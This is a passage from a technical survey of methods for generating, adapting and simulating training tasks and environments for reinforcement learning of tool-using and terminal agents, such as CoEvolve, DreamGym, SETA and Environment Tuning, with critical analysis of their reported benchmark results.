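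Training begins with 100 tasks that a larger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote after exploring without guidance. The agent trains on them with GRPO in groups of eight rollouts, and a program looks for three signals:

- *Forgetting*: the agent scored at least 0.5 on the task in a recent attempt but scores below 0.5 now.
- *Boundary*: the group contains both successes and failures. This is the signal of uncertainty, and for pass-or-fail rewards it is the same thing as a mixed group.
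- *Rare*: the rollout contains a pattern of actions that makes up only a small share, for example under 5%, of all the patterns seen so far.

The forgetting signal flags a task when the agent fails it after succeeding at least once in the previous five attempts. An agent whose pass rate on a task stays at 50% has a 48% chance of meeting this condition, so many flags must mark tasks the agent has never mastered rather than skills it has lost. The signal is still useful, since removing it lowered the average over the two benchmarks by 4.2 points, compared with about 2.2 for each of the other signals.

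Every ten training steps, Qwen3-Max reads the flagged rollouts and summarizes what went wrong, what to explore and which mistakes to avoid. It then does several separate runs in the environment itself for each summary. Another prompt turns the recorded actions and results into a new task, with a request and a sequence of actions that should fulfil it. For example, one original BFCL task is to copy a file and rename the copy, while a generated task is to create a non-empty file, copy it, and confirm that the contents match.

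Before a task enters training, an agent carries out the proposed solution in the environment. A language model then checks whether the agent made the right calls with the right arguments and reached the expected result. Yang and colleagues also keep a task if the attempt fails but the environment returns a positive reward.

### What remains against static tasks

CoEvolve raised the average of five scores, four from AppWorld and one from BFCL, by 19.43 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.58 for Qwen3-4B and 18.14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These gains are over the models before any of this training. Yang and colleagues also trained each model with GRPO on a static set of generated tasks, and reported two of the five scores for it:

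| Model and test | Before training | GRPO on static tasks | CoEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AppWorld | 1.19 | 26.78 | 27.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 13.50 | 56.00 | 61.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 16.67 | 28.57 | 35.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26.50 | 58.00 | 63.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AppWorld | 31.55 | 48.81 | 54.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BFCL | 43.50 | 64.00 | 67.00 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on static tasks. Adapting the tasks added between 1.2 and 7.1 points. Averaged over the two tests, this was 9% of the total gain for Qwen2.5-7B, 22% for Qwen3-4B and 19% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The adaptation took about 10% to 13% of the training time, so it may still be worthwhile.

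Part of that remainder comes from adding new tasks. When Qwen3-Max kept exploring at random during training, the average for Qwen3-4B rose from 43.29 with static tasks to 45.43. Guiding the exploration with the three signals raised it to 49.36. The signals account for about two thirds of the total gain, but this estimate rests on only nine of the 168 AppWorld tasks and five of the 200 BFCL tasks.

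On AppWorld, the Qwen3-4B agent trained with CoEvolve solved 28 tasks that the static version failed, but it failed 16 that the static version solved.

The strength of the model that explores matters about as much as the feedback. When Qwen3-4B did its own exploring, CoEvolve reached 56.5% on BFCL, while training on static tasks written by the same model reached 53%. But static tasks written by Qwen3-Max gave 58% without any feedback. Co-evolution also lost to a method that makes existing tasks harder in steps when researchers at Tencent compared them on terminal tasks.

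### DreamGym: simulating the environment as well

WebRL and CoEvolve need a working environment in which the agent can act. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the environment too, using a language model called the experience model. In this system, DreamGym, the experience model takes in the agent's action, generates the page or message that follows, and at the end classifies the attempt as a success or failure. If an agent practised booking the Vienna trip in DreamGym, the experience model would generate the search results and later the confirmation, without a flight database.

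Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for this role on recorded interactions, including 4,800 trajectories for WebArena. The model predicts the next state by reasoning over the task, the history so far and similar past interactions retrieved from a buffer. The buffer starts with real data and grows as simulated rollouts are added. States are short text descriptions, such as a list of the products on a page, rather than raw web code.

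The experience model also writes new tasks by modifying those with the highest variance in the agent's rewards. With GRPO, Chen and colleagues compute this variance over repeated attempts at the same task, so, unlike in GenEnv, a mixture of trivial and impossible tasks can't score well. They also cap the share of generated tasks to keep the original ones in training.

These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO:

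| Test | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.0% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 70.9% | 66.3% | 75.9% |
| WebArena (websites) | 6.1% | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Training only in simulation came close to training in the real environment on WebShop and fell somewhat short on ALFWorld, by at most 8.8 points across the three models tested with GRPO. Training in simulation and then briefly in the real environment often beat long training in the real environment alone. This combination is the best-supported use of DreamGym, since the real environment can correct some of the errors the agent learned in simulation.

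Chen and colleagues write that agents trained purely in DreamGym exceed a 30% success rate on WebArena, but their results range from 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% can only be a relative gain. Their real-environment baseline was also weak, because they could run only four WebArena sessions at a time. A year earlier, WebRL had trained the same Llama model on the working websites to 42.4% on the same 165 tasks, which shows that reinforcement learning on the real WebArena was feasible. The gap between the two papers' results doesn't show how much worse it is to train in simulation, because WebRL began with a much better imitation-trained agent (20.6%, against 5.5% for Chen and colleagues).

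Without task generation, DreamGym's success rate fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. This shows that new tasks helped, but not that choosing them by reward variance was better than choosing them at random.

### Signals and safeguards

The four systems choose and check new tasks in different ways:

| System | What selects the next task | What keeps out invalid tasks |
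|---|---|---|
| WebRL | Past failures, then the critic's prediction | GPT-4o, with a prompt based on manual review |
| GenEnv | A success rate near 50% across a batch of variations | Checks that outputs parse and run, and a limit on how far the task writer can change |
| CoEvolve | Forgetting, mixed results and rare actions | Carrying out a solution, which a language model then checks |
| DreamGym | Reward variance on a task | No separate check of each new task |

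Failure is the least informative signal, because an agent also fails impossible tasks. WebRL therefore depends heavily on its filters. A mixed group, in which some attempts succeed and others fail, is better evidence that a task is possible. In CoEvolve, the successful attempts took place in a program that executed the agent's actions. In DreamGym, the experience model generated both the responses and the success signal, so a mixed group does not prove that the task is possible on the real site.

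Even a good signal about the old task doesn't show that a new variation can be solved, since the variation may ask for a product that the shop does not sell. CoEvolve protects best against this because it runs a solution to each new task before training on that task. When Yang and colleagues removed this validation, the score fell from 63.0% to 58.5% on BFCL and from 35.71% to 27.38% on AppWorld. Those scores are barely above the 58.0% from training on static tasks on BFCL, and below the 28.57% on AppWorld. In a separate self-play experiment, admitting invalid tasks made training collapse.

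GenEnv has the weakest protection against wrong reference answers. Its checks can confirm that a tool call runs, but not that the environment model's reference answer is correct. If the agent can solve every variation in a batch but half the reference answers are wrong, its measured success rate is 50%, and the environment model earns the maximum reward even though the tasks are too easy and half of them are graded incorrectly.

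### How realistic a simulated environment needs to be

A valid task also needs an environment that responds correctly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven leading models could simulate 167 small software environments. Each model was given the complete current state, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, and was asked for the response and the resulting state. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Their accuracy was 36% to 72% for actions that made one change and 4% or less for actions that made five.

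The response was often right even when the state was wrong, as in 50% to 64% of four models' errors on actions that required three or more changes. An agent could receive a correct booking confirmation while the simulator failed to reduce the number of seats or charge the card. Nothing would look wrong until a later step depended on the missing change. Liu and colleagues required exact matches, even for details a model cannot predict, such as timestamps, and ran the main test with the models' extended reasoning turned off. Both choices probably make the results look worse than they would be in practice. But DreamGym's experience model has to infer the state from the history, which is harder than receiving it.

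Chen and colleagues argue that training needs useful and consistent experience, not a perfect copy of the environment. In support, they had GPT-4o rate sampled trajectories for qualities such as consistency and hallucination, which measures plausibility more than accuracy. They also prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the real environment. The bound subtracts a penalty for the simulator's errors:

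penalty = 2 × [ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P/(1 − γ)²]

ε_R is the largest error in the reward, ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards. With γ = 0.9 (a horizon of roughly ten steps), R_max = 1, no reward error and ε_P = 1%, the penalty is 3.6. A successful task earns only 1 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case, and the evidence for DreamGym is its measured results rather than this proof.

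The errors can also grow during training. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes "hallucination drift", in which the agent reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses become less like those of any real environment. Li and colleagues warn that agents can then learn behaviour that works only in the simulation.

Better simulators produce better agents. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train models specifically to predict how environments respond. They then trained the same agent once with a general-purpose model as the simulator and once with a specialized one, and tested it on two benchmarks of everyday digital work. The agent's scores changed by +1.3 and −0.1 points with the general-purpose model, and rose by 4.3 and 7.1 points with the specialized simulator. The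 team also found that the gains shrink unless the simulator has a detailed description of the starting state.

The difficulty of a simulated task matters as well as its realism. The Qwen team instructed their simulator to make searches harder, for example by hiding the answer or returning partial results, so that the agent had to keep looking. An agent trained this way scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine, even though search was the domain the models simulated least accurately, with a best score of 37.8 out of 100. Control over the difficulty probably made up for the lack of realism. A search agent can learn to rephrase queries and follow up leads even when the facts it finds are invented, whereas an agent learning to book flights needs accurate seat counts.

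## Tencent's terminal environments: making existing tasks harder in steps

GenEnv and CoEvolve use the agent's results to decide what tasks to write next. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that this works less well as the agent improves, because the agent fails less often and its failures provide less information about what to write. The Tencent team instead takes tasks that already work and makes each one harder through a series of edits, before the agent attempts any of them. They call this environment evolution. The agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to edit files, install software and run programs. Each environment has an instruction, an isolated computer with the necessary files, and tests that check the result.

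### Three sources of difficulty

Fan and colleagues describe a solution as a sequence of scenarios and skills. A scenario σ is a situation the agent faces, and a skill κ is what it does about it. For a task with goal g and a solution of L steps, they define the difficulty as

D = Σ [−log p(σ | g) − log p(κ | σ, g)], summed over the L steps

The first term is large when the scenario is unusual for that kind of task. The second is large when agents rarely need that skill in that scenario. Each extra step adds two terms, so longer solutions are harder. If the product of the two probabilities were the same number q at every step, D would be −log(q^L), so the formula extends the earlier calculation of success over many steps.

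If the probabilities come from the agent being trained, D measures how hard the task is for that agent. Fan and colleagues instead use probabilities that represent general knowledge, and suggest that a research agent could estimate them by searching the web. D is then an off-policy measure of difficulty, because it can be computed without running the policy.

One task in *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of terminal tasks, involves a Java program that should count the events in a log by month. The program crashes because it expects the wrong date format. Once the agent fixes the format, the months come out one too low because Java's calendar numbers January as 0. The table shows how each kind of edit might make this task harder. The probabilities in the table are invented.

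| Version | Product of the probabilities | D |
|---|---|---|
| Original: fix the date format, then the month numbers | (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.128 | 2.06 |
| More steps: first merge several overlapping logs and remove duplicates | 0.128 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.032 | 3.44 |
| New scenario: the program silently skips dates it cannot read, so the only symptom is a low total | first 0.5 becomes 0.1, giving 0.026 | 3.67 |
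| Rarer skill: the dates use Japanese era years, which the agent has to convert | first 0.8 becomes 0.1, giving 0.016 | 4.14 |

The formula is based on a single solution, but an agent's pass rate depends on every solution that the tests accept. If the tests check only the finished report, an agent could ignore the Java program and count the events with a short script. Fan and colleagues use the formula to decide what kinds of edits to make, and measure difficulty by running models on the edited tasks.

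They also use it to argue against co-evolution. They say an agent's failures mostly show where it chose the wrong skills in scenarios it already reaches, so tasks built around those failures will not systematically become longer or more unusual. This is a reasonable point about failures, but a task writer can also add steps or new situations. CoEvolve's task writer, for instance, explores the environment before it writes.

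### Planning and repairing a harder task

Several language-model agents carry out each edit in two loops. In the first, a proposer works out the expected sequence of scenarios and skills for the current task. It then changes the sequence by inserting steps or replacing a scenario or skill, and turns the change into a plan. A reviewer checks the plan against a rubric and sends it back for revision until it passes or that kind of edit fails.

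In the second loop, a modifier applies the plan to the environment and repairs the result until it passes three checks:

- The reference solution passes the tests when a program runs it in the environment.
- An empty solution fails the tests.
- A review against a quality rubric finds no problems.

The system tries the three kinds of edit in random order. If the reviewer rejects the plan or the repair budget runs out, the system tries the next kind, and it stops only when all three have failed. If an edit succeeds, the new environment becomes the starting point for the next edit, producing a series of increasingly hard versions. During development, people also reviewed the accepted environments and added a rubric item for each problem the checks had missed, until they found no more.

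The first two checks can miss a hidden requirement. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the instruction required a report with certain counts but did not give the field names, while the tests checked for exact names such as "skipped_oversized". The reference solution passed because the same agent had written both the solution and the tests. GPT-5.4 failed the same two tests in all five attempts.

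The agent that wrote the task consistently missed such flaws when asked to look for ambiguities. A separate judge, which saw the failed attempts and had not helped write the task, was more successful. Based on its findings, Shen and colleagues discarded 94 tasks, about 2% of those they had generated. In Tencent's system, only the rubric review could catch a hidden requirement, and Fan and colleagues do not describe using failed attempts in that review.

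### From 47,678 environments to 500 seeds

Fan and colleagues collected 47,678 terminal environments from public sources and kept 127. Each needed a working reference solution and had to pass a strict quality review. It also had to be hard for Claude Opus 5, meaning that the model succeeded in at most four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average. The team then generated more environments with SkillSynth, its own earlier system, and applied the same filters. They sampled evenly across subject areas to get 500 seeds, the starting points for evolution. At least 373 seeds must have come from SkillSynth, since only 127 public environments passed the filters.

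A setting called evolution effort limits how much one edit can change. Low effort allows a change to one scenario-skill pair, high effort to a run of consecutive pairs, and max effort to any part of the sequence. Fan and colleagues built lineages of 15 generations at each setting and tested them with Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's own Hy4 preview. With low effort, the tasks took more turns, but the pass rate fluctuated and stayed above zero. They suggest that successive edits sometimes changed the same step and partly undid each other. With high and max effort, the pass rate fell steadily to zero. Fan and colleagues chose high effort for training.

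Some of these tasks may have a pass rate of zero because of a hidden requirement, not just because they are very hard. A working reference solution does not rule out such a requirement.

To compare the three kinds of edit, Fan and colleagues applied each one separately to the same seeds and measured the effect on Claude Opus 5:

| Kind of edit | Pass rate after one edit | Turns after one edit | Pass rate per edit, mean of 15 | Turns per edit, mean of 15 |
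|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenario | −4.7 points | +13.5 | −2.9 points | +9.5 |
| Rarer skill | −4.0 points | +12.5 | −2.7 points | +10.6 |
| More steps | −7.1 points | +9.4 | −4.8 points | +7.4 |

All three made the tasks harder and longer. Adding steps lowered the pass rate most but added the fewest turns. An unfamiliar situation can apparently make an agent explore for many turns even when the planned solution has no more steps than before.

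The average drop of 4.8 points is hard to reconcile with how the seeds were selected. Fifteen such drops add up to 72 points, but the same model was supposed to solve each seed at most half the time, so its success rate could fall by at most 50 points. The discrepancy might arise because some lineages ended early or the two measurements used different settings, but Fan and colleagues do not explain it.

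### When the agent moves to the next version

During training, a scheduler takes the agent through each lineage in order. The agent makes eight attempts at the current environment. If more than six succeed, the scheduler moves the agent to the next environment in the same generation, or to the next generation if none remain. Otherwise, the agent stays in the current environment.

Because the rule requires at least seven successes in a single group of eight attempts, luck plays a large part. An agent with a true pass rate of 75% has a 37% chance of moving on after each group, and one with a pass rate of 90% has an 81% chance. RLVE requires 128 attempts before the same kind of decision. Moving on early does less harm if the next version is only slightly harder, as it was on average for Claude Opus 5.

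As in RLVE, the difficulty never goes back down. An impossible environment blocks the rest of its lineage because the agent can never get the seven successes needed to advance. SCALER pauses an environment after repeated failures, but Fan and colleagues don't describe a similar rule.

Over the first 50 training steps, the scheduler produced more mixed groups than a random order of generations did with the same number of rollouts. Tencent's researchers did not compare the two on benchmark accuracy or report how many of the 15 generations the agents worked through. The later generations, which even the strongest models could not solve, may have contributed nothing to training.

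### How far the method is off-policy

The system writes the tasks off-policy, because it can finish every lineage before the agent being trained attempts anything. A developer could therefore build the environments once and use them to train several agents. The system also doesn't depend on a strong agent failing often enough to reveal its weaknesses.

Two other decisions do depend on pass rates. Claude Opus 5's pass rate determines which seeds enter the pool, so a different model would have selected a different pool. The trained agent's own pass rate determines when it moves to a harder version. This is an on-policy measure of difficulty, the kind the formula was meant to replace, but using it here adds almost no computation because GRPO runs the eight attempts anyway.

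The combination makes sense because the slow work of writing and checking tasks happens in advance, and the agent's results control only how quickly the tasks get harder. Its weakness is that the system can edit tasks only to make them harder. The seed tasks were already hard for Claude Opus 5, so a much weaker agent might fail most of them.

### Results against co-evolution and merged tasks

Fan and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The second has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. They fine-tuned each model on its own successful attempts, then trained it for 200 steps with GRPO.

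The test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks. According to its release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), this version corrected 28 tasks from 2.0. Some had instructions that did not match their tests, some relied on outside software that had since changed, and others allowed too little memory or time.

The researchers compared environment evolution with their own versions of two alternatives. One merged two or three tasks that the agent had failed into a single harder task, then merged the results again. The other was a form of co-evolution, which collected weaknesses from the agent's failed attempts and wrote harder tasks around combinations of them, repeating the process after every 50 training steps. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tasks for all three methods, and each method had the same total number of environments. These are the highest scores each reached:

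| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Merged environments | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |

Environment evolution scored 8.6 and 9.8 points higher than co-evolution, or about eight or nine more tasks out of 89. Each score is an average over five runs of the benchmark. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists error margins of 1.8 to 3.3 points, so random variation between benchmark runs probably doesn't explain the lead. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Fan and colleagues don't report repeating the training.

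Both alternatives had weaknesses unrelated to being on-policy. If an agent solves each of two tasks 20% of the time, it will solve both only about 4% of the time, so merging tasks that the agent already fails mostly produces groups in which every attempt fails. The co-evolution method also aimed for harder tasks but had no stated target success rate, whereas GenEnv aims for 50% and CoEvolve looks for mixed results. It updated its tasks every 50 steps, compared with every ten in CoEvolve. It is unclear from the description whether its tasks went through the same repair loop or followed the same kind of schedule.

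So the experiment shows that Tencent's complete system beat these two alternatives, but it doesn't show that the system did better because its tasks were written without the agent's rollouts. Two more runs would help separate the causes. Training on the 500 seeds alone would show how much the harder versions add. Training for all 200 steps on the evolved environments in random order would show how much the schedule adds.

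### The effect of choosing the best checkpoint

Fan and colleagues tested a saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps and reported the highest score from those same tests. This makes the reported scores too high on average, because the highest of 20 scores is likely to be one that random error raised. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.5 points, the highest would overstate the true accuracy by about 2.8 points. The real bias is probably smaller, since the model changed during training and fewer checkpoints were close to the best.

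The bias matters more for the total gain than for the comparison between methods, because each method had the same number of chances to get a lucky score. A method that stops improving early may benefit more, since it has more checkpoints near its maximum. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on a different reinforcement-learning method, found that choosing the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed step added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to its new method. The paper's main results held, although several leads of less than a point changed order. Leads of 8.6 and 9.8 points are unlikely to disappear for this reason.

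A developer who wants to use the model must also find the best checkpoint without knowing the test results. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no clear evidence that choosing a checkpoint with a limited validation set beats keeping the last one. It recommends settling on a checkpoint before running an independent test. For Tencent's models, that could mean using other terminal tasks to choose the checkpoint and then running Terminal-Bench once, or reporting the score at step 200.

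The size of the total gain is also uncertain because the reported starting scores differ. Fan and colleagues report improvements of 14.4 and 18.0 points, which imply starting scores of 57.1% and 46.9%. The models' developer reported higher scores, even though it used Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version on which most models do worse. It reported 59.3% for the first model in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* announcement and 51.5% for the second in another Alibaba Cloud post.

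The difference may come from the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Alibaba used one called Terminus-2, and Fan and colleagues used Claude Code. *Benchmarks as Software*, the audit behind version 2.1, found that switching harness could lower a model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may also have lowered the scores. If so, part of the gain only made up for that loss. Neither possibility affects the comparison between the three methods, because they started from the same checkpoints.

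The results are hard to compare with other published scores because scores depend partly on computing resources. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than with strictly enforced limits. Fan and colleagues gave every task 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and four hours. Their Qwen model scored 71.5%, slightly above the 68.9% that Snorkel AI lists for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, but that doesn't establish that the Qwen model is better.

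### SETA: harder, easier or different

Shen and colleagues also edit existing terminal tasks, but they choose the edit according to how well the agent does. They first generated 3,255 tasks from sources such as Stack Overflow questions and data-science notebooks. They then measured the pass rate of Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train, and applied this rule:

| Agent's result on the task | Edit | Example |
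|---|---|---|
| Solves it more than half the time | Make it harder | Add integrity checks and recovery from errors to a file-copying task |
| Solves it sometimes, but no more than half the time | Change the context and keep the difficulty | Replace an image converter that refuses to write PDFs with a web server that refuses to serve JSON files |
| Never solves it, but passes some tests | Make it easier | Reduce a system of several services to one |

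This added 1,312 tasks, for a total of 4,567. Most of the edits changed difficulty as Shen and colleagues intended. Among 505 tasks meant to be easier, the median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38%, and 77% of the tasks became easier. Among 143 tasks meant to be harder, the median fell from 83% to 69%, but only 60% of the tasks became harder. Telling a language model to make a task harder is therefore an unreliable way to control difficulty, so it makes sense to measure the pass rate again after the edit, as SETA does.

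A weak agent also needs easier versions of tasks. The simplified tasks outnumbered the harder ones by more than three to one, and a system that could only add difficulty could not have usefully adapted the tasks that were simplified.

For training, Shen and colleagues removed tasks that were too hard for the model and sampled 560 of the rest. After training with GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 7.8% to 17.8% on Terminal-Bench 1.0 and from 3.1% to 10.7% on version 2.0. The 12% in the abstract is the best of eight test runs on version 2.0, where the best run before training scored 3.6%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 40% to 43% on version 2.0, with a reported deviation of 2.5 points. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries rose from 54% to 58%.

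Some of Qwen3-8B's improvement carried over to other programming work. With four tries per task, its success rate rose from 15% to 24% on translating C programs into Rust and from 7.5% to 15% on repairing small programs. On CompileBench, which tests building real software, it went from solving one of 15 tasks (6.7%) to six (40%).

These results show that the dataset is useful for training, but not whether the edited tasks helped, because no run left them out. The reward is another possible cause. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, which raised the share of tasks with varied rewards from 49% to 86%.

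### A direct test of choosing the edit by pass rate

In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that choice more directly. Their system measures the agent's pass rate on a task and predicts how each possible edit would change it. They assume that a harder version lowers the pass rate by 25 points, an easier version raises it by 25, and a variation leaves it the same. The increase or decrease is only about 16 points if the edit also moves to a neighbouring skill. The system then chooses the edit whose predicted pass rate is closest to 50%. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, the system makes a harder version, with a predicted pass rate of 65%. If the agent never solves the task, it makes an easier version, with a predicted pass rate of 25%.

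Wu and colleagues present these shifts as rough assumptions for ranking the options. Measured effects elsewhere differ a good deal. One of Tencent's edits lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate by 4 to 7 points on average, while the share of tests passed on SETA's simplified tasks changed by a median of 32 points.

To test the rule, they trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 100 environments from each of four methods, with the same checks on every environment. The other three methods applied the same recipe to every task. Few-shot prompting wrote close variations, Self-Instruct invented related tasks, and Evol-Instruct made tasks deeper or broader:

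| Training tasks | tb-core (terminal tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the best fixed recipe was only 1.3 to 2.4 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a two-point improvement in a single run can come from luck, and Wu and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error margins. Still, coming first on all three is mild evidence that using the agent's pass rate helps Envs-FORGE choose the right edit.

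That result is compatible with Tencent's. Fan and colleagues showed that a system with no access to the agent's failures can produce useful tasks, while Wu and colleagues used only the pass rate, without analysing what went wrong. Envs-FORGE and SETA both measured the pass rate before training and then trained on a fixed set of tasks, so unlike Tencent's scheduler, neither responded to the agent's later progress in these experiments.

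## Environment Tuning: staged lessons, corrective feedback and partial credit

Tencent's system and SETA edit the tasks but don't try to improve the environment's error messages. If an agent misreads a vague error, it can fail every attempt at a task it was close to solving. In *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Environment Tuning, which changes the error messages and the scoring as well as the order of the tasks. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

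Lu and colleagues used the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that also appeared in the GenEnv and CoEvolve experiments. Each of its 800 tasks is a conversation in which a user makes several requests, and the agent passes only if it gets every turn right. The tasks come in four equal groups. The first group, the base tasks, gives the agent everything it needs. In the second, a request leaves out a necessary detail, so the agent has to ask for it. In the third, a necessary tool is missing, and the agent has to point that out. In the fourth, the agent has to find the relevant information in long outputs. They trained on 100 tasks from each group and kept the other 400 for testing.

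### Four stages

| Stage | Training tasks | What earns a reward | Error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small set | Correct format and valid tool calls | Ordinary |
| 2 | Base tasks | Share of turns completed | Corrective |
| 3 | All four groups | Share of turns completed | Corrective |
| 4 | All four groups | Share of turns completed | Ordinary |

The first stage teaches only syntax. Its reward is the share of turns in the correct format plus the share of tool calls with valid arguments, or zero if the agent never tries a tool. An agent that formats four of five turns correctly and makes eight calls, six of them valid, earns 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55 out of a possible 2, whether or not the calls helped the user.

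The agent moves to the next stage when its accuracy on a validation set has stopped rising and the size of the training updates is steady. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, left stage 2 when it could solve only 32% of the base test tasks. RLVE and Tencent's scheduler instead wait until the agent has nearly mastered the current level. Under Environment Tuning's rule, impossible tasks can't hold the agent back, but a temporary plateau could move it on too early.

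Lu and colleagues give no numerical threshold for either condition, so the decision seems to rest on their judgment of the training curves. They also took their 100 validation tasks from the 400 test tasks, none of which they had trained on. Unless they left those 100 out of the final scores, they used part of the test set to decide when to change stages.

### One failed call, two error messages

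In one example, a user wants the price of a business-class flight to Pinehaven. The flight tool accepts only airport codes, but the agent enters the name of the city.

| Environment | Error message | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "No available route for the given airports" | Concludes that the flight is impossible and gives up |
| Corrective | "Invalid airport code[s]", with the name Pinehaven and advice to find the code with another tool | Looks up the nearest airport, gets the code PHW and finds a price of $3,800 |

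The corrective message doesn't give the code or name the lookup tool, so the agent still has to work out how to recover. Other corrective messages explain a tool's rules. For instance, the delete command in BFCL's file system accepts a file name but not a full path. If the agent gives a path, the ordinary error says the file doesn't exist, even if it does, while the corrective message says that paths are not allowed.

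These messages can also give GRPO more to learn from, because a hint that lets two of eight failing attempts recover produces a group with both successes and failures.

### Credit for a partly completed task

From stage 2 onwards, the agent earns a progress reward, which is the share of turns it completes correctly:

progress reward = (1/T) × Σ (state × result), summed over the T turns

State is 1 if the environment's data match the reference after the turn, and result is 1 if the tools returned the expected information. Both are otherwise 0. Here is an invented five-turn task in which the agent looks up the wrong insurance price:

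| Request | State | Result | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest airport | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book a flight for Friday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up the price of insurance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the insurance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send the itinerary to a colleague | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent had instead booked the flight for Saturday and never corrected it, the booking data would have stayed wrong for the rest of the conversation, so only the first turn would have counted and the reward would have been 0.2. The progress reward therefore penalizes lasting mistakes more heavily and gives the agent a reason to repair them.

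If four attempts in a group score 0.8 and the other four score 0.2, their advantages are +1 and −1, whereas pass-or-fail rewards would all be 0.

The reward depends on an accurate reference for every turn. In the Pinehaven example, the reference solution uses the airport codes CRH and PHV, but the tools returned CWH and PHW. The agent might therefore not have earned full credit, even though it recovered successfully.

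### Results inside and outside the training distribution

Lu and colleagues applied the method to two general-purpose models and to two, ToolACE-2 and watt-tool-8B, whose developers had already fine-tuned them to use tools. This table compares them with xLAM-2-8b, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating recorded examples. The last three tests use tasks and tools from outside the training distribution:

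| Model | BFCL multi-turn | Web search | Memory | ACEBench Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.00 | – | – | – |
| with Environment Tuning | 36.92 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.48 | 1.00 | 15.91 | 1.65 |
| with Environment Tuning | 28.25 | 15.00 | 18.06 | 4.17 |
| ToolACE-2 | 37.99 | 9.00 | 22.80 | 8.34 |
| with Environment Tuning | 47.18 | 14.00 | 19.57 | 15.00 |
| watt-tool-8B | 35.74 | 4.00 | 13.33 | 2.50 |
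| with Environment Tuning | 54.34 | 8.00 | 19.35 | 7.50 |
| xLAM-2-8b (supervised) | 70.50 | 5.00 | 13.33 | 1.65 |

All four models improved on unseen BFCL tasks. Those tasks use the same tools as the training tasks, so some of the improvement may come from learning rules such as the one about file paths. Every score on the other tests also rose except ToolACE-2's memory score (eight of nine), so the agents learned something more general too. ACEBench scores move in steps of roughly 3 to 5 points, so the gains there may amount to only a few tasks.

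Lu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning overfits, citing xLAM-2-8b, which scores 70.5% on BFCL but only 5% on web search. That 5% is still higher than the 1% scored by their baseline, Llama-3.1-8B. ToolACE-2, which also learned from examples, beats the same baseline on all three outside tests before any Environment Tuning. So the evidence shows that a high BFCL score may not carry over to other tools, but not that supervised fine-tuning generally makes models worse at them. Lu and colleagues did not run a direct comparison, which would fine-tune the same starting model on worked solutions to the same 400 tasks.

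### What each component contributed

The stage-by-stage results for Qwen2.5-7B show steady gains after the syntax lessons:

| Training | Average on BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|
| None | 7.00 |
| GRPO on all 400 tasks from the start | 17.42 |
| Stage 1 | 15.50 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 25.83 |
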